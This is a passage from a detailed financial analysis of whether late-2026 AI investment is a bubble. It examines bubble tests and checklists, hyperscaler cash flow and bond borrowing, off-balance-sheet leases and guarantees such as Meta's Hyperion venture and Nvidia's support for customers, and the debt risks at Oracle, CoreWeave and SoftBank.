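The higher crash risk might also reflect volatility rather than overpricing. Industries whose shares have just doubled tend to be volatile, and volatile shares suffer more 40% falls even when nobody has paid too much. If volatility were the whole explanation, a boom should also make a further boom more likely. *Bubbles for Fama*, an earlier draft of the study (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017), reported that it did not, but the abstract of the published version omits this finding. The sample is also small. Even if the 40 booms were independent, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%, and the range is wider because industries often boom together.

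By this test, the American market as a whole is far from a bubble. According to Morningstar, the S&P 500 rose 31% between 5 November 2024 and 12 November 2026. An AI industry would have had to gain more than 131% to beat that by 100 percentage points. Chip makers are the most likely candidates, but a very large gain in one share, such as Micron, is not enough, because the definition applies to an industry's total return. If chip makers did qualify, the chance of a crash within two years would be about even, based on the historical record.

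### Checklists

Fortune reported in February 2026 that the market met three of Lamont's four conditions for a bubble. In Acadian's *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, Lamont explains these conditions, which he calls the "Four Horsemen", and applies them to the American stock market as a whole. His test could therefore miss a bubble limited to AI shares. The conditions have changed since February, though not all in the same direction.

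| Condition | What Lamont looks for | February 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Prices unreasonably high by historical norms and expert opinion | Met | Met on the cyclically adjusted ratio, but not on the forward ratio |
| Bubble beliefs | Unusually many people who think prices are too high but will rise further | Met | Uncertain, since many of those who warn of a bubble expect prices to fall |
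| Issuance | Companies selling unusually large amounts of new shares | Not met | Partly met, after SpaceX's record listing in June |
| Inflows | New investors pouring into the market | Met | Probably met, judging by Dalio's remarks in August about inexperienced investors |

Lamont gives most weight to whether companies are issuing shares, because executives know their companies better than anyone and have good reason to sell shares when the price is too high. Companies that expect their shares to fall do not usually buy them back. In February he pointed out that American companies had bought back about $1 trillion of their own shares in a year. He also noted in Acadian's *Bubble Watch, Part 3* that four of the five largest had reduced their number of shares over the previous three years.

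The evidence is now less clear. In May Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for new listings in 2026 to a record $225 billion. By the standard Lamont set in advance, listings on that scale are a sign of a bubble. But if companies are still buying back $1 trillion of shares a year, the total supply is shrinking, and the condition is not met by his broader measure, which subtracts buybacks from new shares. SpaceX's shares had also fallen below their offer price by August, which suggests the public was not buying new shares indiscriminately.

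Lamont became more worried in June because of two signs that are not on his list. Profit forecasts were optimistic, and returns on different shares varied widely within the same month. This variation, called dispersion, reached 15.0% in April and 15.6% in May for world markets, about twice the average since 1995. Only December 1999 and February 2000 were higher. He called 2026 similar to 1999 in this respect but declined to say that there was a bubble, because a real change in companies' prospects could also produce such numbers. New warning signs can be informative, but anyone who adds them needs to be equally willing to add reassuring signs.

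The investor Ruchir Sharma uses a different list in *The four ‘O’s that shape a bubble* (Sharma, 2026): overvaluation, over-ownership, over-investment and over-leverage (too much debt). He measures overvaluation by how much prices have risen. He noted that in major bubbles since the 1970s, prices rose tenfold over 10 to 15 years, after inflation, and that US technology shares had recently done the same.

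The two lists differ most over the data centres. Sharma treats excessive investment as itself a sign of a bubble. Lamont calls the hyperscalers' spending a "rational gamble", like drilling for oil, which can be a reasonable decision even if the well turns out to be dry. He accepts that they may be building too many data centres, but does not think this proves that their shares are overpriced. Sharma's list is therefore closer to Cuban's concerns about borrowing and overbuilding, while Lamont's is closer to the strict question of whether shares are overpriced.

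A checklist also doesn't show how much each condition matters. Neither author has claimed that meeting three conditions out of four means a 75% chance of a bubble. High prices and a rush of new investors often occur together, so meeting both conditions is weaker evidence than meeting two unrelated ones.

### Who calls it a bubble, and who doesn't

Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, told Bartlett's podcast that this was "the biggest investment bubble in American history". He judges this by valuation. In a January 2026 paper, he and the financial historian Edward Chancellor found that share prices, relative to companies' book value and long-run earnings, had been higher only in 1929, 1972, 1999–2000 and 2021. He describes the AI boom as a bubble inside an older one that began to burst in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT revived it.

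Grantham warned of the Japanese, dot-com and American housing bubbles before they burst, so his view is worth considering. But his account of 2022 is hard to refute, because he treats the market's recovery as a postponement of the crash. An investor who acted on his view by selling out of the S&P 500 in 2021 and staying out has also missed a rise of more than 50%.

Dalio uses several indicators, and his view has become firmer. In June he told Bloomberg that his bubble measures for American shares were "close to—not at" the levels of 1929 and 2000. By August he agreed with Grantham and saw "classic signs" of a bubble, though he insisted that bubbles are a matter of degree. He was especially concerned about inexperienced investors buying funds that borrow to magnify gains. He said the two things that usually end a bubble are rising interest rates and a flood of new shares. His criterion is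 closer to Cuban's than Grantham's is, because it covers buyers' behaviour as well as price.

The best argument against a bubble is that the profits are real. Ed Yardeni, an American market strategist, calls this an "earnings-led bull market". EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reports his firm's figures up to 21 October, which show forecast profits up 31% since January and the S&P 500 up 13.3%. In a classic bubble, prices rise faster than profits, but here they had risen more slowly than forecast profits. In *US MARKETS CALL*, Yardeni (2026) attributed the sell-off in early November to fears of a political backlash against data centres, saw it as an opportunity to buy, and kept his year-end target of 7,900 for the index.

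Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, made a similar point a year earlier. It found that only 4% of the technology and telecoms companies in the S&P 500 were losing money, compared with 12% just before the dot-com crash, according to Fortune (2025). That difference is important, but the figure leaves out OpenAI, which was unprofitable and not listed. The losses of the present boom may be in private companies, while their listed suppliers report profits.

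Yardeni's evidence shows that investors have been paying less for each dollar of expected profit in 2026, which contradicts the claim that they are paying ever more. It does not address Oppenheimer and Berezin's suspicion that the profits themselves depend on a temporary burst of spending. Grantham accuses investors in a boom of "double-counting prosperity", meaning that they pay a high multiple of profits that are already unusually high. Judged by the forward ratio, investors in November 2026 were paying for unusually high profits, but not at a high multiple. It will become clearer whether they paid too much when the hyperscalers stop increasing their orders and the chip makers have to report profits without that help.

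## How much the largest technology companies are borrowing

Most hyperscalers' orders for chips and buildings now exceed the cash they bring in. As Cuban put it, they "are borrowing more than they're making". Anyone can check this against the cash flow statement in a company's quarterly report.

### Working through Meta's third quarter

A company's cash flow statement has three parts. The first shows operating cash flow, which is roughly what customers paid minus the cash cost of running the business. The second covers investing, including purchases of property and equipment. Subtracting those purchases from operating cash flow gives free cash flow. The third covers financing, including how much debt the company issued and repaid. Debt issued minus debt repaid is net borrowing, which a reader can compare with operating cash flow and profit.

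Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% on a year earlier. Its operations generated $32.79 billion of cash, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. Capital spending was $34.91 billion, including repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like a purchase with a loan. Free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $2.12 billion, compared with plus $10.63 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Over that year, operating cash flow grew by about 9% and capital spending by 80%.

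This shortfall doesn't prove Cuban right. Meta made a profit of $9.86 billion in the quarter, so borrowing the whole $2.12 billion would have added debt equal to only about a fifth of that profit. The profit was also unusually low because Meta took a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that earnings per share would have been $7.40 without the charge, instead of $3.83. Meta will pay the settlement over a decade, so much of the cost that lowered this quarter's profit will reduce its cash only in later years.

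Companies often borrow more than they need in a given quarter, so the amount they owe is a better measure than one quarter's borrowing. Meta (2026) reported long-term debt of $83.66 billion at the end of June, up from $58.74 billion six months earlier. Meta borrowed heavily, but the increase of about $25 billion was less than its profit of $42.6 billion over the same period.

### The four companies compared

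| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Third-quarter profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | −$42.4bn | $20.7bn |
| Alphabet | Third quarter of 2026 | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | $26.2bn |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | $32.8bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn | $9.9bn |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2026 | More than its cash capital spending | $45.2bn, including finance leases | Positive | $36.6bn |

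The rows are not perfectly comparable. Amazon (2026) highlights cash flow over twelve months and deducts incentives and the proceeds of property sales from its capital spending. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes leased equipment, so subtracting it from operating cash flow would not give free cash flow. The Chinese news service 财联社 (2026), in *微软，业绩全面超预期*, reported that Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, unlike that of the other hyperscalers. Microsoft also returned $10.2 billion to shareholders during the quarter through dividends and share repurchases, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

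If "borrowing more than they're making" means that spending exceeds the cash coming in, it is true of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, but not of Microsoft. If it means that new debt exceeds profit, Alphabet is the clearest case. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reported that Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of notes (a type of bond) in the third quarter, $2.5 billion more than its profit. Amazon's cash shortfall for a whole year was about twice its profit for one quarter, so borrowing just enough to cover the shortfall would have added much less debt than its annual profit.

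Even Alphabet's result depends on the measure. Its new notes exceeded its profit but came to about two-thirds of its operating cash flow. Profit would also have exceeded the new debt if Alphabet's shareholdings in other companies had not lost $8.7 billion of value before tax. Shareholdings can also raise profit, as in the third quarter of 2025, when Amazon's profit included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its stake in the AI company Anthropic.

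The timing of payments also distorts a single quarter's figures. In the third quarter, changes in items such as unpaid bills and stocks of equipment used $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash. Without them, its free cash flow would have been about $8.4 billion. Free cash flow was minus $4.8 billion over the first nine months of 2026 and plus $19.7 billion over the twelve months to September. The trend is still clearly downward, since the third quarter was the second in a row with negative free cash flow. Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, attributed the first of these to heavy AI spending.

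Alphabet also raised far more than its $9.1 billion shortfall. It sold $12.4 billion of new shares in addition to the notes, for a total of $41.1 billion, and bought back no shares. A company does not have to repay the people who buy its new shares, so the sale makes Alphabet safer to lend to, although existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the business. Meta may also sell shares, as it plans a new class of non-voting stock. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) reported that Meta said in a filing that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

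### What they plan to spend

The cash shortfalls appeared because capital spending has nearly doubled in a year.

| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128bn | About $220bn |
| Alphabet | $91bn | $195bn–$205bn |
| Microsoft | About $118bn | About $170bn |
| Meta | About $72bn | $135bn–$145bn |
| Total | About $410bn | $720bn–$740bn |

Amazon's spending plan, which it raised from $200 billion in July, also includes robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Microsoft had planned to spend $175 billion, according to 财联社, but in October it expected to spend about $170 billion, the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *微软最新财报出炉* (2026).

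Amazon has told investors only that its spending will rise significantly in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Gerut quotes a broader forecast from Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who expects capital spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. If operating cash flow grows more slowly than spending, the shortfalls will widen and Cuban's statement will become true of more companies.

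Much of this future spending is already under contract. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to spend more than $3 trillion. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. It measures promised spending rather than debt. A commitment to buy electricity in 2035, for example, carries no interest today, and the buyer will get the electricity in return. But such commitments limit a company's ability to cut back if demand is lower than expected.

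Alphabet listed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started in its quarterly filing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The purchase commitments alone equal about five years of its current operating cash flow. Customers have signed contracts that should bring Alphabet $567.7 billion of revenue, though it will have to spend some of that on serving them.

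### The bonds

Until recently, the four hyperscalers paid for nearly everything with their own cash. The four and Oracle issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025, according to Bank of America, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. Meta alone sold $30 billion in October. The four hyperscalers still made well over $350 billion in profit that year, so on the strict reading, Cuban's statement would have been false of them as a group.

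In February 2026 Alphabet sold £1 billion of bonds that it does not have to repay for 100 years. AI chips may be out of date within five years, so the buyers are relying on Alphabet still having some profitable business in the 2120s. They are also taking a large risk on interest rates. If a 100-year bond pays 6% a year and the market rate rises to 7%, its price falls by about 14%, because the buyer keeps receiving the lower rate for a century. The price of a five-year bond would fall by about 4%. Long bonds are safer than short ones for the borrower, because Alphabet has fixed its interest cost and never has to refinance that debt in a crisis.

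Borrowing across the wider industry has been erratic. In *AI*, a newsletter post about data-centre financing, Parekh (2026) put worldwide AI debt issuance at $113 billion in June 2026 and $23 billion in September. Multiplying either month's total by twelve would give a misleading annual figure.

### Whether the debt is dangerous

Credit rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade borrowers on their ability to repay. S&P's grades run from AAA down to D, for default. Bonds rated BBB− or higher count as investment grade, which many pension funds and insurers require. At the end of 2025, S&P rated Microsoft AAA, Alphabet AA+, Amazon AA and Meta AA−, all at least six steps above BBB−.

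Ratings have two known weaknesses. The borrower usually pays for them, and agencies can be slow to react or wrong, as they were about American mortgage securities before 2008. A high rating also indicates only that the borrower is likely to repay its debt. Alphabet could waste $200 billion on data centres and still repay every lender in full, and the loss would fall on its shareholders.

A second measure divides debt by yearly earnings, usually before interest, tax and depreciation. A company that owes $300 million and earns $100 million has a ratio of 3. Depreciation is the yearly share of the cost of long-lasting equipment. Not subtracting it brings earnings closer to the cash available to pay lenders, but it also makes debt look more manageable than it is at companies that must keep replacing chips.

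Meta's operating cash flow was $96.87 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $10.8 billion a month. At that rate, Meta could have repaid its June debt of $83.66 billion in about eight months if it had stopped building. This is well within the year or two that would count against Cuban's claim. The calculation leaves out leases and debt held outside Meta's accounts, such as that of its Hyperion data centre venture.

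The main reply to Cuban is that the companies entered the boom with little debt and enormous profits, and can borrow a great deal before they are in danger. In the third quarter of 2026 the four made $93 billion between them. Three of them have negative free cash flow because they chose to build. Unlike most struggling airlines with negative free cash flow, they could make it positive again by building less, although their contracts would make this slow.

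The reply is convincing about the present level of debt, but less so about the trend. Meta's long-term debt nearly tripled in the eighteen months to June 2026, from $28.8 billion. If Meta borrowed another $200 billion, the low end of "hundreds of billions", its debt would equal a little over two years of operating cash flow at the current rate. It would then fail the test unless cash flow also grew, which depends on what the data centres earn.

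### The government's debt

Cuban linked the hyperscalers' borrowing to the federal government's. He gave two figures that can be checked, a ten-year Treasury rate of about 5.2% and yearly interest of $1 trillion "at current interest rates". The Treasury publishes the ten-year yield every working day, and before 2026 the yield had last reached 5.2% in mid-2007.

The second figure is about right. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget forecasts for Congress, projected in February 2026 that net interest would be about $1 trillion in the fiscal year ending in September. The Treasury's gross figure, about $1.2 trillion for fiscal 2025, is higher mainly because it includes interest the government credits to its own trust funds, such as Social Security's.

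The government owes outside lenders about $32 trillion, so $1 trillion in annual interest is an average rate of a little over 3%. That is below current rates because much of the debt dates from years when borrowing was cheaper. If the government had to refinance all of it at 5.2%, it would pay nearly $1.7 trillion a year. Cuban's remark therefore understates the problem, though interest costs will rise only as old bonds mature.

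Debt that matures within a year shows how quickly this can happen. Fortune estimated in October that a one-point rise in the Federal Reserve's interest rate would cost $95 billion a year. This implies that about $9.5 trillion of debt would soon move to the new rate, since 1% of $9.5 trillion is $95 billion. The Treasury has to refinance close to that amount every year, roughly a third of its marketable debt. The first year's cost would be lower, because a bond that matures in November pays its old rate until then. If the debt matured evenly through the year, the extra interest in the first twelve months would be about half of $95 billion.

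A rise of 4.8 points, from 5.2% to 10%, the highest rate Cuban mentioned, would eventually add $456 billion a year in interest on $9.5 trillion of debt, not counting new deficits or longer bonds. This assumes that short-term rates, at which the Treasury refinances most of its maturing debt, rise as much as the ten-year yield. They often don't, because the Federal Reserve controls short-term rates much more closely.

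### Whether AI borrowing crowds out other borrowers

How far a new borrower crowds out others depends on how much extra saving higher interest rates attract. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for each one-point rise in rates, savers lend $200 billion more a year and businesses and households borrow $300 billion less. If technology companies now want to borrow an extra $250 billion a year whatever the rate, rates have to rise by half a point. Savers then lend $100 billion more, and other borrowers give up $150 billion. Crowding out is usually partial in this way, and savings from abroad would reduce it further.

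Counting only bonds can understate the pressure on the supply of money available to lend. When Alphabet bought back its own shares, the sellers could lend the cash they received. Alphabet now spends that money on data centres instead. A company that sells its government bonds to pay for chips has borrowed nothing, but somebody else has to buy those bonds. Total investment therefore matters as well as debt. Parekh puts the AI build-out at 3.6% of American economic output, compared with 1.1% for the internet and telecoms boom at its peak.

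There is little evidence that this borrowing has raised rates for other people. Yields have been high while AI borrowing was heavy, but expected inflation and the federal deficit, which the CBO projected at about $1.9 trillion for fiscal 2026, also affect yields. The timing also suggests that AI debt is not the main cause. By Parekh's figures, new AI debt fell by 80% between June and September, yet Cuban still quoted a yield of 5.2% in October. This timing evidence is weak because lenders also respond to the borrowing they expect next year.

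As a rule of thumb, the CBO estimates that long-term interest rates rise by about 0.02 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in federal debt as a share of the economy. If private debt has a similar effect, $500 billion of AI borrowing, about 1.6% of the American economy, would raise rates by roughly 0.03 points. That would add about $3 billion in interest on the $9.5 trillion that the government refinances in a year, far less than $1 trillion.

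A sustained boom would have a larger effect. If AI investment stayed at 3.6% of the economy for three years and was all borrowed, the same rule implies that rates would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, adding around $800 a year to the interest on a $400,000 mortgage. This estimate is probably too high, since the hyperscalers still pay for most of their spending from operating cash flow. But the rule describes gradual changes in government debt, so it may underestimate the effect of a sudden rush of corporate bonds.

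The clearest signs of strain in October 2026 were inside the AI industry rather than at other companies. Parekh quotes a data centre executive who told the Financial Times that it was "much harder today to finance a data centre". So far the weaker companies building for AI are the most likely to be crowded out, rather than families who want a mortgage. If AI bonds were crowding out other companies, a manufacturer with an unchanged credit rating should have to pay a larger premium over the government's rate to borrow.

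## Riskier borrowers and debt outside the main companies' accounts

The hyperscalers' reported debt is only part of the borrowing behind their data centres. Other companies borrow to build for them, and lenders agree because a hyperscaler has promised to rent the building or cover a loss on it. The loan appears in the builder's accounts, and the hyperscaler mentions its promise in a footnote.

The US Federal Reserve added up these promises in its November 2026 report on financial stability. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that seven companies (the four hyperscalers, Oracle, Broadcom and Nvidia) had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and had more than $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees. The debt on their own books was around $800 billion.

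Anyone can trace these sums in a company's filings. A lease appears in the notes on leases until the tenant can use the building, when it becomes a liability on the balance sheet. Other notes list purchase commitments, guarantees and "variable interest entities", which can include separate companies that the filer supports but does not treat as its own. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings for mid-2026.

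| Type of promise | Total | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

Guarantees therefore make up only about 4% of the $3.18 trillion, and the rest is the companies' own rent and orders. Adding the whole sum to their debt would be wrong, because many payments are due decades from now. At 6% interest, $1 billion of rent due in 15 years is worth only about $420 million today. Counting both a hyperscaler's lease and the loan that a builder raised against it would also count the same money twice.

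### Meta's Hyperion project

Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana, is an example of how a company can get a building without reporting the debt. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital for the campus. Blue Owl is an investment firm known for private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of by banks or through public bond markets). Funds it manages own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. The partners expected the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment to cost about $27 billion.

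Most of the money came from bondholders. A special purpose vehicle, which is a separate company set up to own one project and its debt, sold about $27 billion of bonds that pay 6.58% a year and mature in 2049. The fund manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of them. The interest rate was roughly one percentage point higher than on Meta's own long-term bonds. On $27 billion, that difference is about $270 million a year, which is roughly what Meta pays through its rent to keep the debt off its books and be free to leave.

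The rent has to cover the payments to bondholders. If the venture repaid the bonds in equal yearly instalments over 20 years, it would need about $2.5 billion a year, ignoring interest during construction and Blue Owl's profit. Meta's operations currently generate that much cash in about a week.

Meta's leases are due to begin in 2029 and last only four years, though Meta can extend them. Bondholders would not normally lend for 24 years against a four-year lease, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years of operation and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to pay the difference, up to a cap. Cape Fear puts the most that Meta could pay under such guarantees at $28 billion.

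On the repayment schedule above, the venture would still owe about $24 billion after the first four years. If Meta left then and the campus sold for only $14 billion, Meta would have to pay the remaining $10 billion, assuming the guarantee covered the debt in full. It would already have paid about $10 billion in rent. The bondholders would be repaid in full, but Blue Owl's investors, who are paid after them, could lose their stake. The bondholders are more exposed after the guarantee ends in about 2045, when the venture would still owe around $8.5 billion.

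Meta has recorded no liability for the Louisiana guarantee because payments "are not probable", according to the filing that Cape Fear quotes. Under US accounting rules, a company in Meta's position records such a payment only if it will probably have to make it. A 20% chance of paying $10 billion therefore adds nothing to reported debt, although its expected cost is $2 billion. The rules also let Meta leave out rent after the first four years unless it is "reasonably certain" to renew the lease. If Meta had a 70% chance of renewing, that might not count as reasonably certain, and a payment for leaving would not be probable either. Neither the later rent nor the guarantee would then appear as a liability, although Meta would have to pay one or the other in most cases.

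Chips make these arrangements more attractive. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), chips last only four to six years, so technology companies want short leases and offer guarantees to persuade lenders to accept them. Hyperion shows that Meta owes more than its reported debt. But the loan depends on Meta, which can easily afford the rent, so by the test set at the start, Hyperion counts against Cuban's claim.

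### Nvidia's support for its customers

Cuban said Nvidia was in effect "subsidizing half the industry" because it has the cash. On its earnings call in August 2026, Nvidia said it had invested nearly $50 billion in the labs that build the leading AI models, according to Tiarsmith. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, put Nvidia's stakes at $101 billion after including other start-ups and neoclouds (newer companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out).

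Nvidia also gives its customers longer to pay. Tunguz calculated that Nvidia's average time to collect a bill had risen from 45 to 60 days, and that customers owed it $63 billion. On quarterly sales of $96 billion, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion more credit to customers.

Nvidia's guarantees have grown much faster. In July it had disclosed only $3.5 billion in lease guarantees, according to James's *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee so OpenAI can lease SoftBank's 10-gigawatt Ohio* (2026). In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for PORTS-Pike, an Ohio campus that SB Energy, controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building for OpenAI. This raised the maximum total to $108.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported a newer maximum of $118 billion, none of which Nvidia had yet had to pay.

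Published descriptions of the Ohio guarantee differ. Dina (2026) wrote in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that it covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent. Cape Fear quotes terms under which Nvidia pays after "specified tenant insolvency or uncured monetary default events". Both can be correct if OpenAI's failure to pay triggers the guarantee and the fall in the buildings' value determines how much Nvidia owes. The guarantee takes effect as each lease starts and shrinks over 20 years. Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November, said it applies only once financing, land, power and computing equipment purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

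Nvidia can afford to pay the full $118 billion, which is less than two quarters' profit at its third-quarter rate of $64.9 billion. But if OpenAI could not pay its rent, demand for AI computing would probably be weak, which would also make the Ohio buildings worth less. Nvidia would then have to pay on the guarantee while its chip sales were falling and its shares in OpenAI were losing value.

Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure "over time, subject to definitive agreements". The money would come from outside investors rather than Nvidia, and most of it may never be raised. If the funds do lend it, their investors will bear any losses unless Nvidia guarantees these loans as well.

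#### One dollar round the loop

Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its customers, lends to them or guarantees their debts, and they spend the money on its products. Suppose Nvidia pays $1 for new shares in an AI laboratory, which spends the dollar on computing from a neocloud. The neocloud spends 40 cents on electricity, buildings, staff and interest, and 60 cents on Nvidia chips that cost 15 cents to make. Nvidia reports 60 cents of sales and 45 cents of profit, and lists its shares in the laboratory at $1. But it has 55 cents less cash than it started with, and no customer has yet paid for any AI.

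Borrowing makes the loop larger. If the laboratory signs a contract to pay the neocloud $1 a year for four years, the neocloud may be able to borrow $3 against the contract and spend it all on chips. Nvidia's dollar has produced $3 of sales, though the laboratory has the money for only the first year.

A supplier's funding of its customer can still be ordinary supplier credit. Car makers lend to people who buy their cars, and the sales are real because most buyers repay the loans from their wages. Likewise, an AI laboratory's demand for chips is real if outside customers will pay enough for its AI to cover the computing costs, but false if the laboratory can keep buying only while its supplier keeps funding it. Conditions on the money make false demand more likely. For example, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment in Ohio, so sales there do not show that it would have chosen Nvidia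 without the guarantee.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said chip makers and large cloud companies hold more than $100 billion of shares in AI developers and young cloud companies. These holdings are small for the suppliers but essential for the companies they fund, which will eventually need paying customers to replace that money, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

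Kress estimates that the main AI laboratories will account for about 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2026. If so, most of its sales do not come directly from the companies it has invested in most heavily. The laboratories' true share is probably higher, because they also rent computing from cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips. Even so, Cuban's "half the industry" is hard to support if he meant half of sales.

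#### The comparison with Lucent

Lucent, an American maker of telephone and internet equipment, took the same kind of risk in the dot-com years. By 2000 it had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to customers, many of them young telecoms companies with little revenue. One of them, Winstar, had a credit line of up to $2 billion from Lucent and went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent lost money on the loans and lost the customers. Its sales fell by more than half in two years.

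Lucent's commitments were about 24% of its yearly sales, and Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees is about 27% of its yearly data centre revenue at the latest quarterly rate. But Lucent's commitments exceeded its profit in even its best year, whereas Nvidia could cover its guarantees with about six months of profit. Lending to customers is therefore much less likely to ruin Nvidia than it was to ruin Lucent. Nvidia's sales could still fall as Lucent's did if its customers ran out of money.

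Nvidia rejects the criticism. In a memo to analysts in November 2025, it said it did not rely on lending to customers to increase its revenue. By August 2026 its management acknowledged "the scale of this support" and said that some people would call it circular financing, but added, "We see it differently." The 2025 statement was easier to defend when Nvidia's guarantees were small. The best argument for the later position is that power and buildings are scarce, and that guarantees help creditworthy projects start sooner. Whether this argument is right depends on the laboratories' revenue.

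### Oracle, CoreWeave and SoftBank

The hyperscalers could stop building and repay their debts from cash flow. Oracle, CoreWeave and SoftBank have less room for error, and all three depend heavily on OpenAI or a few other customers.

Oracle is an established software company that now builds data centres for OpenAI, which agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing from it over roughly five years. At the end of November 2025, Oracle had about $108 billion of debt and was paying around $1 billion in interest a quarter. S&P cut its credit rating to BBB− in July 2026, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒. One more cut would take its bonds below investment grade, or "junk", and some funds would have to sell them.

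Banks including Santander and Jefferies also had trouble selling about $18 billion of loans for Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico tied to Oracle. Traders quoted the loans in September at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. If the banks sold them all at 90 cents, they would lose $1.8 billion. 商傳媒 attributed the low price to problems with the project, namely construction delays and doubts about its power supply, as well as to Oracle's growing debt.

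CoreWeave, a neocloud, is much weaker. It had $72 billion of liabilities and 51 data centres in October, according to Parekh's summary of the New York Times article *Weak Links Start to Show in A.I. Borrowing*. In the third quarter of 2025, its interest expense was about $311 million, or 23% of its $1.36 billion revenue. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, though CoreWeave has since signed large contracts with OpenAI and Meta.

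Parekh notes that CoreWeave rents data centres for 15 years or more but rents out the computing for shorter periods. Its particular risk is that later customers may pay less than the lease costs. Suppose a data centre costs it $100 million a year for 15 years, and a customer pays $150 million a year for the first five. CoreWeave makes a profit of $250 million in that time. If the next customers pay only $75 million a year, it loses all of that profit over the remaining ten years. Some investors compare it to WeWork, which rented offices for long periods, let them out for short ones and went bankrupt in 2023. CoreWeave rejects the comparison, and its customers are larger and safer than most of WeWork's were.

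In mid-October the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, and investors were pricing in a more than 60% chance that the company would miss payments. The chance of default can be estimated from the yield. If safe government bonds pay 5%, investors in CoreWeave want an extra 10 percentage points. If they expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, a yearly default risk of about 17% (10 ÷ 60) would justify the extra yield. Over five years, the chance of default is then about 60%. The true chance is probably lower, because investors also want to be paid for taking risk and for holding a bond that is hard to sell. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market moves irrational, and its shares recovered somewhat after Huang defended the company.

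Premiums on credit default swaps, a form of insurance on debt, give a similar measure. The buyer pays the premium every year and receives compensation if the borrower defaults. In December 2025, before S&P cut Oracle's rating, insuring its debt for five years already cost more than 1.2% a year, or over $120,000 for $10 million of debt. In September 2026 Apollo warned that the big cloud companies' debt cost 0.6 percentage points more to insure than banks' debt, up from no difference. These premiums can rise because banks that have lent a lot to one company are buying protection, even if the company's prospects haven't changed.

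SoftBank depends on OpenAI both as one of its largest shareholders and as the majority owner of SB Energy. According to Parekh, SB Energy has yet to complete a data centre but needs $174 billion of capital to deliver $430 billion of contracted work, mostly for OpenAI. SB Energy has put its stock market listing on hold. If OpenAI cut its spending, SoftBank's shares in OpenAI would probably fall in value and SB Energy would lose its main source of income. Large loans that depend on one customer and a supplier's guarantee would support Cuban's claim, and this is the clearest case of them.

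Smaller builders have the same problem. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the contracts held by Nscale, a British neocloud. Anthropic can cancel a $45 billion deal if a project in West Virginia falls too far behind schedule. A contract with a rich customer therefore protects a lender only if the builder can finish on time.

### The tightening of autumn 2026

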